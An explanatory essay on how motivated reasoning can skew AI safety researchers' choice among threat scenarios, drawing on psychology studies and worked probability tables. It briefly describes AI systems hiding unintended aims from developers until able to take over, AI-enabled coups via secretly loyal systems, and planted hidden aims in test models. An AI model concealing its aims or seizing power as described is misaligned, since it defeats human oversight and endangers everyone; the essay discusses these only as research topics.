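# Motivated reasoning in AI safety researchers' choice of threat scenario

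## What goes into choosing a threat scenario

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, and nobody can prepare for every version at once, so each researcher has to choose a threat scenario to work on. Motivated reasoning, the unconscious steering of thought towards a conclusion one wants for reasons other than the evidence, can distort that choice. A researcher may come to believe in whichever danger her own skills happen to address. She can also make the opposite mistake and drop work at which she has a real advantage because of a prestigious argument that some other danger matters most. Recognising either mistake requires some idea of what a sound choice would take into account.

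A threat scenario is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, specific enough to guide what to work on. People in the field more often call this a "threat model". The entry *Threat models* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, defines the term as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah wants a threat model to combine a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, with a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe.

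Shah gives an example of each half missing. The first is the "utility maximiser", a machine that pursues a fixed goal as hard as it can and gathers power and resources on the way. It comes with a risk model, which suggests remedies such as building systems that optimise less hard. But without an account of how anyone would end up building such a machine, Shah cannot say how likely it is. The second is language models, which are a plausible route to powerful AI, but until someone explains how they lead to disaster, there is no remedy to look for.

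### Three scenarios

In scenario A, an AI system has aims its developers never intended, hides them while people can still correct it, and takes over once it is strong enough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, that such systems may seek power to reach those goals, and that they could succeed in disempowering humanity.

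In scenario B, humans gradually lose control as AI does more of the work of the economy and government, without any AI system plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human labour and thought, and that once this dependence ends, humans' loss of influence could become irreversible.

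In scenario C, a small group or one person uses AI to seize power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The paper describes leaders who no longer need human supporters because they have AI soldiers and officials loyal only to them, or who build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people trust.

These scenarios concern future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the judgment of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. Estimates of the overall danger therefore rest on argument more than on observation, and they vary widely, from 10% to 99.99% in the same article. The article also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

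Researchers also disagree about which scenario is most likely. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of scenario A, two explicitly rejected it, and others worried more about extreme inequality or failing institutions. The interviewer chose the experts partly for their diversity of opinion, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. An older poll of researchers, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, also found considerable disagreement. The median answers gave each of five named scenarios a conditional probability of between 10% and 12.5%, and gave "other scenarios" 20%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two leading accounts of gradual disempowerment (scenario B) and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

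The disagreement matters more because no single programme of work covers all three scenarios. Researchers trying to prevent A look for ways to keep AI systems honest and test new models for dangerous capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent B. They ask for "substantially different technical research and policy interventions", including attempts to protect human influence and to measure how much of it has already been lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, so much of the work has to happen downstream, in managing how society absorbs AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. To prevent C, Forethought recommends rules that forbid AI systems from assisting coups,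 audits for secret loyalties, security measures that constrain even a company's own executives, and military procurement from several suppliers.

Some of this work overlaps. An audit that can find an AI system's hidden loyalty to a chief executive could probably also find a hidden aim of the system's own. But a person who spends five years on the rules for military procurement has done very little about A. The safety team at the AI company DeepMind gave a similar practical reason for reviewing the existing threat models for misaligned AI, saying it wanted to generate better research projects and set better priorities among them.

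### Probability and leverage

A scenario's likelihood alone cannot determine whether researchers should focus on it. Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* wanted the field to focus on human-level AI that develops from current language models, regardless of how likely that is, because researchers can study those models now but cannot study a system from some future paradigm. The write-up compares this to paying attention to a truck careening towards you, even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you.

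Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this second consideration leverage, defined as "the expected impact, given some strategy, conditional on that timelines scenario". The note is about timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level, but the definition applies to any scenario. Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if the scenario turned out to be real. Probability is weighed separately and still matters because, as Forethought says, a large enough difference in probability can outweigh a difference in leverage.

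Leverage also depends on whether other problems go well enough for one's progress to matter, not only on the chance of making progress. For work against an AI takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future if no takeover occurs. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth less in a world that would probably fall to a dictator anyway.

Forethought adds that leverage depends on the resources and skills that a person brings, so that a researcher who can start today and a funder may do best to aim at different dates. It keeps all of this in one quantity. For the question of motivated reasoning it helps to pull the quantity apart:

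leverage = general opportunity × personal fit

This split is this report's own and does not come from Forethought. General opportunity is the part of leverage that is the same for everyone, namely how much a typical competent worker could change in that scenario. Personal fit is how much more or less a particular person would achieve than that worker.

General opportunity resembles what 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is meant to measure with three factors: how much good solving the problem would do, what fraction of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how few resources already go to it. A problem can do well on two of these and still be a poor choice. The charity's example is ageing, a huge and neglected cause of ill health that many scientists consider very hard to do anything about. The framework scores the scale of an existential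 danger by how much the risk of extinction would fall if someone solved the problem, so the score already includes how likely the danger is. Here probability has its own column, so anyone who borrows a scale score from elsewhere may count probability twice.

For personal fit there is a close precedent. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines it as how well a person can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, and observes that, if one reads fit as relative impact, it multiplies with the average impact of the job. EA Forum's *Personal fit*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes it a ratio: the person's productivity divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take the job. A fit of 1 is therefore typical, 2 is twice as productive and 0.5 half as productive. (Comparative advantage, which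 depends on what the other available people would have to give up, is a different notion.)

Fit can make a large difference to how much a person contributes. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top tenth of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On average, a member of the top group contributed about five times the overall mean and a member of the bottom group about 0.3 times, a ratio of roughly 17. Luck accounts for some of the gap. Fit is also hard to predict. In the meta-analysis that the charity reports, even employers' best selection methods correlate only about 0.4 with later performance. People's estimates of their own fit are guesses too, though they can test them by trying the work.

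### The table

Put together, the pieces give

value of working on a scenario = probability × general opportunity × personal fit

An interpretability researcher examines the internal workings of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, to work out how it produces its behaviour. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The skill is directly relevant to A, since one hope is that it will catch deception before a system goes into use. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts, thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely, though networks may turn out to have no structure that humans can understand. The skill has some use against C, in audits for secret loyalties, and less against B, where the problems are mostly in markets and institutions. For a social scientist, the order is nearly reversed, with skills that are more useful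 against B than against A.

The numbers below are invented. In this example, exactly one of the three scenarios is the real danger, so the probabilities add up to 1, and both people agree on the values in the first two columns.

| Scenario | Probability | General opportunity | Interpretability researcher: fit | Interpretability researcher: value | Social scientist: fit | Social scientist: value |
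|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI hides its aims, then takes over | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| B: gradual loss of human control | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| C: small group seizes power with AI | 0.4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

For the interpretability researcher, A comes to 0.1 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.45, B to 0.25 and C to 0.60, so she should work on C, even though she thinks B is the most likely scenario and her skills best suit A. The social scientist gets 0.06, 0.80 and 0.40, and should work on B. They agree about how likely each danger is and how much an ordinary worker could do about it, and both choices are right. So the fact that two people work on different scenarios is not, by itself, evidence that either has reasoned badly.

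General opportunity has no natural unit. Multiplying the whole column by ten would leave the rankings the same, so only the ratios matter. The ratio between B and C has some support. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, whereas Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk of coups very low if work on them starts now. The 3 for A is easier to dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues say that most past work on existential risk from AI has focused on abrupt takeover and deliberate misuse, and a field usually takes its best opportunities first.

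Assuming that only one scenario is real simplifies considerably, because one scenario can turn into another. A would-be dictator might stage a coup with AI systems that are only pretending to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed at first, until the systems seized power themselves, which would turn C into A. The boundaries between scenarios are also partly a matter of choice, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

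Real estimates would also be much less exact than these. 80,000 Hours compares problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and it treats a gap of three points or fewer (a factor of about thirty) as a close call. By that standard, the interpretability researcher's 0.60 against 0.45 is a tie, and even the social scientist's 0.80 against 0.06 is not quite decisive. Picking a career by the largest product would therefore be a mistake. The table is more useful for separating three questions that are easy to confuse: what is likely to happen, what people in general could do about it, and what this particular person could do.

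Both errors mishandle fit. In the first, the researcher is good at the work that A calls for, and this leads her, without her noticing, to think A more likely than her evidence warrants. Her skill then counts twice, once as fit and once in the inflated probability. In the second, she leaves fit out and multiplies probability by general opportunity alone. This gives the right answer for a typical competent worker, and she assumes it is also the right answer for her.

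## What motivated reasoning is, and what it is confused with

When a researcher's skill raises her estimate of scenario A, her reasoning goes wrong somewhere between the evidence and the estimate, though she is not lying and has not decided to fool herself. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gave an account of how this happens that psychologists still use as a starting point. Kunda defined a motive as any wish about how a piece of reasoning should come out. She separated accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. Both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. With an accuracy goal, a person draws on those she considers most appropriate, and with a directional goal, on those most likely to produce the answer she wants.

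People can have accuracy and directional goals at once. A researcher can sincerely want to know which danger is real and also hope that it is the one she trained for. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that psychologists usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

Kunda argued that people adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know. In one of her experiments, students watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated him as less able than those who expected to play on his team did. They also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average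 student was better at it. But even they rated him above average, because they could not explain away a perfect score.

Motivated reasoning also requires enough material to build a case from. Kunda describes a study in which men who expected to date a woman did not rate her as any more likeable, which Kunda attributes to how little they knew about her, mainly her tastes in things like food and colours. Threat scenarios provide much more material, since there are long, intelligent arguments for A, B and C, and none of them is decisive. A researcher who would like A to be likely can come to favour it without believing anything false, just because the arguments for A come to mind first.

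### Where it acts

Motives can affect which evidence people look for. Kunda left most of the research on this out of her review, and the best numbers come from a meta-analysis by Hart, Albarracín, Eagly and colleagues (2009), *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*. It pooled studies in which people chose between information that supported their existing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. On average people preferred supporting information, with an effect of d = 0.36 (d measures a difference in standard deviations). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, a later journal article, counts 91 studies and restates the effect as 1.92 supporting pieces for every opposing one. The 1.92 is actually an odds ratio, which the standard conversion from d reproduces (exp(0.36 × π/√3) = 1.92). Dolores Albarracín, one of the meta-analysts,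 said in an Illinois News Bureau release that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

Not all of that preference is motivated. Someone with good reasons to believe in A may expect articles against A to be worse, and so skip them. But the preference was stronger among people strongly committed to their belief and weaker when something had just supported it, as one would expect if people were partly looking for reassurance. Reading the other side doesn't prove fairness either, since people sometimes do it to prepare a rebuttal, as Hutmacher and colleagues note.

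AI safety researchers have usually already encountered the main arguments for all three scenarios. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd suggests that experts are selective mostly about which arguments they take seriously and think through. Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI safety, and his essay applies that research to disagreements in the field.

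Motives also affect how closely people scrutinize evidence. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups found more wrong with the study they disliked. Their complaints about small samples and missing controls were reasonable, but whether they raised them depended more on the study's conclusion than on its methods. Even so, after reading only one study, and before the experimenters supplied any criticisms of it, both groups had moved towards its conclusion. Herd estimates that this kind of bias typically shifts people's ratings of evidence by 8% to 16%, based on his own rough translation of a meta-analysis of political bias.

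The evidence on memory is weaker. In another experiment that Kunda reports, students who were led to think introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times they had acted introverted. But Hutmacher and colleagues report that the pooled effect is small and that the effect varies a lot between studies. People have some reason to remember facts that go against what they want to believe, because they need to answer them.

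Motivated reasoning can also affect when people stop thinking about a question. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski described reasoning as a process that "freezes" at some point, and an accuracy goal delays the freezing. A directional goal can make people stop sooner when they like the answer and later when they don't. Herd reports an experiment on political arguments in which the people with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge took 25% to 50% longer over arguments they disagreed with. Most of the extra thinking went into criticising those arguments. A researcher who accepts a paper supporting A in an afternoon, then looks for holes in a paper about B for a month, might mistake this uneven scrutiny for rigour.

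### What a false belief costs the believer

Economists have an explanation for when a wish will strongly influence a belief. George Akerlof and William Dickens put forward an early form of it in 1982, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed it in 2016. They treat a belief as something people hold partly for its benefits. On this account, a person keeps a comforting belief when the comfort outweighs the expected harm to her from being wrong. Comfort here means anything pleasant or useful about the belief, including the feeling that one's training matters.

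A toy version, simpler than anything in that literature, shows what follows. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of p percent and the person believes p + x. Each extra point brings her comfort c, while the expected cost of error grows with the square of the distortion, as kx²/2. Her net benefit is cx − kx²/2, which is greatest at

x = c / k

So the bias grows with the comfort the belief gives and shrinks as k, the harm an error does to the believer herself, increases. The value of k is small if mistakes come to light late or never, or if other people bear the consequences.

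Suppose the evidence supports 20%, c is 2 and k is 0.4. Then x is 5 and she believes 25%. If k falls to 0.05, x is 40 and she would like to believe 60%, but Kunda's limit caps her belief. If the best case she can build justifies only 15 points more than the evidence does, she stops at 35%.

Threat scenarios look like a case of small k. The catastrophes have not happened, so no researcher finds out this year that she overrated A. Herd draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition becomes reliable only where there are stable regularities, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet these conditions. Herd groups broad questions about AI's future with long-range geopolitical forecasting, which does not.

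Other people also bear most of the harm from a mistake. If one researcher works on the wrong scenario, the chance of catastrophe might rise by one in a million (an invented figure). Her own expected loss is then a millionth of what her life is worth to her, but she gets her salary, her colleagues' respect and a sense of being useful every month.

I would expect the fit to be imperfect, though, for reasons that the formula leaves out.

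Many people entered AI safety because they care what happens to everyone, and they may feel a loss to others almost as their own, which raises k by an unknown amount. Researchers can also get some feedback quickly. An interpretability researcher can learn within weeks whether her tool finds a hidden aim that colleagues planted in a test model. She learns about her fit and the general opportunity from this, but hardly anything about how likely A is. The formula also doesn't show which conclusion is more comforting. Herd mentions hope for a bright future, attachment to a theory or a group, and pride in being willing to face doom, all of which compete with the wish to see one's skills matter.

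### An experiment with debaters

Debating tournaments routinely assign positions at random, which nobody can do with researchers' careers, so they can be used to test whether a person's position changes her beliefs. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran field experiments at four international competitions, with 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions. The organisers assigned each team to argue for or against a motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. They answered a survey just before the debate and another after it, about an hour later.

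In the survey, debaters gave the probability that factual statements, each of which would help one side, were true. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates, excluding their own, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. For the two probability questions, they could win a cash prize. Their chance of winning it fell with the square of their error, so honest answers gave them the best chance.

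Before the motions came out, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) apart on the facts and 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations) apart on which side had the stronger case. The gap in donations was only 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant. For comparison, debaters' own political leanings moved their factual beliefs by 4.6 points.

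Across the three measures, the effects averaged 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.87 average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may pick topics with plenty of room for bias. The gaps they found persisted after an hour of hearing both sides, at 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 on the strength of the case, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. In the online tournaments, most of the factual gap was still there the next day. Experience helped with only one of the measures. The more experienced half of the debaters shifted about 4 points on the facts, against 10 for the others, but they were just as overconfident about their side's case.

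The experiments also tested the economists' prediction. The online tournaments offered a prize of either 5 or 50 euros for an accurate answer. If money were the only cost of error, x = c/k implies that the larger prize would cut the shift to a tenth. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, but that drop could be due to chance.

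This counts against the simplest form of the model, though less than the tenfold increase suggests. Even with the large prize, the bias cost a debater only about 2 euros on average. Debaters also saw the size of the prize next to the question, after they had prepared. Kunda reports earlier experiments in which a reason to be accurate reduced bias if people had it before they saw the evidence, but had no effect if it came afterwards. Similarly, starting to worry about accuracy may not reduce bias in a researcher who has already spent ten years on scenario A.

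Because the organisers assigned the sides at random, the role must have caused the shift. It is less certain that a wish to be right caused it. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance explained 14% of the shift on the facts and 44% of the shift in confidence. A debater who forgot to allow for her one-sided preparation would also shift, even if she had no wish to be right. The size of the debaters' shift is a poor guide to that of a researcher who writes grant proposals about A, because she prepares one side for years but can also look things up and talk to people who disagree.

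Herd tries to estimate the total effect on a belief about AI by multiplying the biases at each stage, once for the person's own bias and once for the people she trusts. In his table, a belief that deserves 50% rises to 58% in a very careful thinker, 69% in someone who is careful only about selecting evidence, and 86% in a typical thinker. These numbers are very rough, as he says. The figure for selecting evidence comes from Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the one for how people frame the question is, in his words, a "pure wild guess", and he assumes that social influence roughly doubles everything. The typical thinker's 86% is also doubtful because reading twice as many articles in favour of a belief does not make the case for it look twice as strong to someone who remembers how she chose them. It is plausible that biases can build on each other, but the percentages should be given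 almost no weight.

### Other explanations for the same belief

Suppose an interpretability researcher puts the probability of scenario A at 40%, while the table in the previous section lists it at 10%. Motivated reasoning is one of several possible explanations for the gap.

Motivated reasoning can be confused with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. Herd treats motivated reasoning as one cause of confirmation bias, but there are others. In one puzzle, people have to decide which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Only about a quarter choose the card that could refute the rule, although they have no stake in whether it is true. In an experiment that Herd cites, the share who tested a rule properly rose from about 15% to about 50% when the rule implied that they might die early, which gave them a motive to refute it. In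 AI safety, the two biases can have opposite effects. A researcher who has believed in a threat scenario for ten years and dreads it may dismiss good news because it contradicts her belief, even though she wants it to be true.

People can also disagree because they started from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the new evidence. Suppose two researchers read about an AI system that hid its aims in a test, and both think this result is three times as likely if A is the real danger as if it isn't. The one who started at 10% should move to 25%, and the one who started at 40% should move to 67%. They are now further apart, though neither has made a mistake. Herd cites a formal proof that when a study measures people's motives only indirectly and doesn't measure their prior beliefs, an unbiased reasoner with suitable priors could have produced the same results.

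Some studies avoid this problem. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but men showed no such difference, though they presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine. A 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe measured beliefs and preferences separately and found that both affected how people rated a study's methods. Herd concludes that much of the bias, but not all of it, is probably motivated, and he admits that the direct evidence is limited. Tracing a judgment to a prior belief doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since that belief may have come from earlier wishful thinking.

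Herd gives two more explanations that don't require a motive. People discount evidence from sources they distrust, as when a researcher gives little weight to a company's reassuring study of its own model. They also prefer beliefs that fit together, so someone who already thinks that AI systems will be capable and hard to understand may find A easier to believe than a scenario that fits her other views less well. Both habits are often sensible, but they can also keep people from correcting a mistaken belief.

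In self-selection, unlike in motivated reasoning, the belief comes before the skill. For example, a student reads about deceptive AI, finds the argument convincing and trains in interpretability because of it. Years later, her skills match her beliefs. A survey of specialists' opinions at a single moment could not distinguish her from a colleague who learned the skill first and adopted the belief afterwards.

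Or the researcher may know more. Someone who has spent years looking inside neural networks may have seen signs of concealment that a social scientist would miss, in which case her 40% deserves more weight than the social scientist's 10%. Expertise and bias can also occur together. According to Herd, knowledge and intelligence do not usually reduce confirmation bias, because they help people defend their conclusions as well as correct them. Telling expertise from bias requires some independent standard of who was right.

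Finally, a researcher who privately thinks C is the most likely scenario may write a proposal about A because a funder prefers it. This is strategy rather than motivated reasoning, because her beliefs have not changed, though they may change later. In a 1959 experiment, people told others that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who received one dollar for this later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who had received nothing. Those who received twenty dollars rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual interpretation is that twenty dollars gave people a good enough reason to say it, so they had less need to believe it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a researcher who overstates the case for A in return for very little money is more likely to come to believe it than one who does so for a large grant.

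## Believing in the scenario that suits one's skills

An interpretability researcher spends her working week on the kind of failure that scenario A describes. She plants hidden aims in test models and looks for them, and she knows several specific ways such an aim could survive testing. She can explain step by step how an AI system might deceive its developers, but she probably has only a rough idea of how governments might stop needing their citizens. This difference in detail comes from her training, and each specific step she adds to a story makes that exact story less likely, because one more thing has to happen. Even so, it is easy to mistake the more detailed scenario for the more likely one, and a researcher with no stake in the answer could do the same.

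Her job also requires her to argue for A. She explains its dangers to funders, prospective students and critics, and hardly anyone asks her for the best case for B. Michelle, who ran Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge income to charity, described this problem in a comment on Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). She was deeply unsure which cause was best, but people assumed that she favoured fighting poverty and asked her to defend it, once on a panel where others argued for helping animals and reducing existential risk. She thought that people who keep making the best case for one view can easily come to believe it more than the others. She also warned that onlookers may accuse such people of rationalising when they are knowingly presenting one side. In the debating experiments, people's beliefs shifted in a similar way after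 only 15 minutes of preparation.

If A turned out to be unlikely, she might lose her funding, her papers would matter less, and she would have to accept having spent years on the wrong danger. In the formula x = c/k, these possible losses raise c, the comfort she gets from believing in A. The formula also implies that people whose skill has only one use should be the most biased, since they have the most to lose. An interpretability researcher has some protection, because she could use her skill against C.

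Experience can also have the opposite effect. Someone who has repeatedly seen colleagues find planted aims within days may think A less likely than outsiders do.

### Counting fit twice

In the invented table from the opening section, the interpretability researcher gave A a probability of 0.1, and her best choice was C. Suppose her job gradually leads her to raise A to 0.2. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so she lowers B to 0.45 and C to 0.35, and changes nothing else.

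| Scenario | General opportunity × her fit | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI hides its aims, then takes over | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| B: gradual loss of human control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| C: small group seizes power with AI | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

She now switches from C to A. The calculation already included her fit for A, which is 1.5. Raising the probability of A counts that fit a second time, because she would not have raised the probability if she had trained in something else. With the original probabilities, her fit for A would have to be about 3.4 to give A the same lead over C.

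A much smaller error would have been enough. If she takes the extra probability from B and C in proportion, A overtakes C at about 0.13, a shift of three percentage points. The social scientist is much less vulnerable to such an error, since A would have to reach about 0.6 to overtake B for him. A small bias therefore matters most to people whose best two options are already close.

By the original probabilities, her work on A is worth 0.45 and her work on C would have been worth 0.60, so the mistake loses a quarter of what she could have achieved. The loss can be larger when other people adopt her estimate. A recruit with a fit of 1 for everything has no special skill to protect and should work on C (0.80, against 0.50 for B and 0.30 for A). If she had talked herself into an estimate of 0.25 for A and he accepted her figures, he would choose A, at 0.75 against 0.67 for C, and lose more than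 half of what he could have achieved.

She could also have left the probability alone and doubled the general opportunity for A from 3 to 6, which gives the same 0.90. This error is harder to notice because general opportunities, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1.

### Suspicious convergence

Lewis begins with an imaginary conversation in which Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says that she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver answers that giving to the opera is best for that too. People in effective altruism have come to call this suspicious convergence, which means finding that what one already did or wanted is also best by a new and different standard.

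The reason for doubting Oliver is partly statistical. Suppose someone scores every possible donation twice, once for what it does for the arts and once for what it does for human welfare. The same donation will always come top on both if the scores are perfectly correlated, and hardly ever if they are unrelated. Lewis thinks most pairs of standards are somewhere in between, like running and throwing. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but top athletes train for one at the expense of the other, so the best runner is rarely the best thrower. Chance has the same effect even without a trade-off. A fast serve helps in tennis, but the fastest server isn't the best player, because many others serve nearly as fast and one of them will be better at the rest of the game.

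The same option coming first on two standards is less surprising when there are few options, when the standards are strongly correlated, or when the scores are so widely spread that one option may be far ahead. With hundreds of charities, the same one is very unlikely to come first on two unrelated standards, but a randomly assigned skill would match the most likely of three threat scenarios a third of the time. So when one researcher's skills suit the scenario she thinks most likely, that is weak evidence of anything. The odds against ten researchers with randomly assigned skills all showing this match would be about 59,000 to one. Nobody assigns skills at random, so a pattern like that would rule out luck without showing that bias was the cause.

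Lewis suggests that people also treat it as a warning sign when a big change in their beliefs leaves their plans unchanged. Someone who becomes convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly should usually reconsider her career and her giving, and she should be suspicious if she finds new reasons for her old choices instead. For example, a supporter of global poverty charities might accept the importance of the far future and then conclude that poverty charities are the best way to improve it. People who argue this way tend to stop at a convenient point. The supporter says that trying to help the far future directly is speculative, but doesn't check whether the long-run effects of fighting poverty are any less speculative.

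In AI safety, the equivalent might be a researcher who has always worked on A and becomes convinced that C is more likely. She correctly points out that interpretability is also useful against C, in audits for secret loyalties, and C is her best choice in the table. But the best project against A is unlikely to also be the best project against C. Lewis makes the same point about animal charities: people who support them for the sake of the far future should expect different animal charities to be best, yet they usually recommend the same ones as before. So we would expect her research to change, perhaps to studying loyalties that an executive planted on purpose instead of aims that arose by accident. If she changes only the introduction to her grant proposal, she has probably not taken C seriously.

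Oliver could be biased and still be right, and rejecting a claim only because of its source is a fallacy. Lewis still thinks a listener should discount what a partisan says. For example, someone unsure whether God exists who hears a persuasive case from a Christian apologist should remember that the apologist probably selected the evidence. But Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver, because she may be wrong about his bias and his reasons may still teach her something. Accusing him of bias is less useful, since he can easily accuse her of some bias in return.

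Lewis admits he argued this way about global poverty, and suspects that his decision to stay in medicine isn't really based on the merits either. He can't think of good examples among causes concerned with the far future, which usually include AI safety, and attributes this to his own bias or to the kind of people those causes attract.

### Best for her, or most likely

Lewis's suspicion about people who never change career comes with an exception for personal fit. The exception matters for threat scenarios, because it separates two claims that sound alike:

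- The scenario that is best for me to work on suits my skills.
- The scenario that is most likely to happen suits my skills.

We would expect the work that is best for her to suit her skills, since fit is one of the three factors in the product. If everyone chose well, most people would work on something they were good at. Fit doesn't explain the claim about likelihood, because whether AI systems will one day deceive their developers does not depend on what one researcher studied at university. She and the social scientist should differ in fit. They can also assign different probabilities if they have different evidence or started from different priors, but not simply because their skills differ.

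"I work on A because I'm unusually good at it" is therefore a respectable reason, but it is probably hard to put in a grant proposal. "This danger is only 10% likely, but I am the right person for it" sounds weak next to "this is the greatest danger we face", and a researcher who repeatedly makes the second claim when she means the first may lose track of which she believes.

Skill and likelihood are somewhat related, however, because a field trains people for the dangers it takes seriously. If well-informed people built up interpretability because they thought A was likely, the large number of interpretability researchers is some evidence for A. But this evidence comes from those original judgments, so it shouldn't count again for every student who later trained because of them.

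### Five specialists

How much an outsider should learn from a specialist saying that her own scenario is the most likely depends on how often she would say so even if it weren't. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that there are five scenarios with one specialist each, and that before anyone speaks, each scenario has a 20% chance of being the most likely. A specialist says that her own scenario is the most likely 95% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it isn't.

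In 1,000 cases like this, the specialist's scenario is the likeliest in 200, and she says so in 190 of them. In the other 800 it isn't, and she says so in 480. Altogether she makes the claim 670 times and is right 190 times, so

190 / 670 ≈ 28%

Her opinion has moved the outsider from 20% to 28%, much less than her confidence might suggest. The shift is small mainly because specialists wrongly name their own scenario 60% of the time. If they did so only 10% of the time, the same statement would raise the probability to about 70%.

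A specialist who says that her own scenario is not the most likely one gives much stronger evidence than a specialist who says that it is. She would say this in 10 of the 200 cases where her scenario is the most likely and in 320 of the 800 where it isn't, so the probability that it is the most likely falls from 20% to 3%. An interpretability researcher who thinks people worry too much about deceptive AI deserves more attention than one who thinks they worry too little, at least if she has nothing to gain from being a contrarian.

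If all five specialists name their own scenarios as the most likely, at least four are wrong. The outsider learns nothing about which one is right, because the statements cancel out and the probability of each scenario returns to 20%. If one specialist names her own and the other four each say that theirs is not the most likely, the probability of her scenario rises to 76%. This assumes that the five decide independently, but colleagues who attend the same conferences rarely do.

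The calculation is the same whether the 60% arises because specialists want their scenario to be the likeliest or because they entered the field already believing it was. An outsider should expect specialists to call their own scenario the likeliest, and should discount the claim accordingly. It is harder to say what the specialist herself should do, since she knows her arguments and they look good to her.

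### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar problem in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, using his own graduate education as an example. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) tells the story in detail. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what the words mean. A synthetic one depends on how the world is.) Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

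A review of Cohen's book in the New Left Review interprets him as proposing that it is irrational to keep such a belief after seeing that a different upbringing would have produced a rival one. The reviewer finds this strained, because few people would call their beliefs irrational just because some case they have not yet heard might be equally strong. The objection is fair for someone who grew up among people of one opinion, but it doesn't apply to the Oxford philosophers, who had heard the other side's case. It applies only partly to AI safety researchers, who have usually heard the main arguments for several scenarios.

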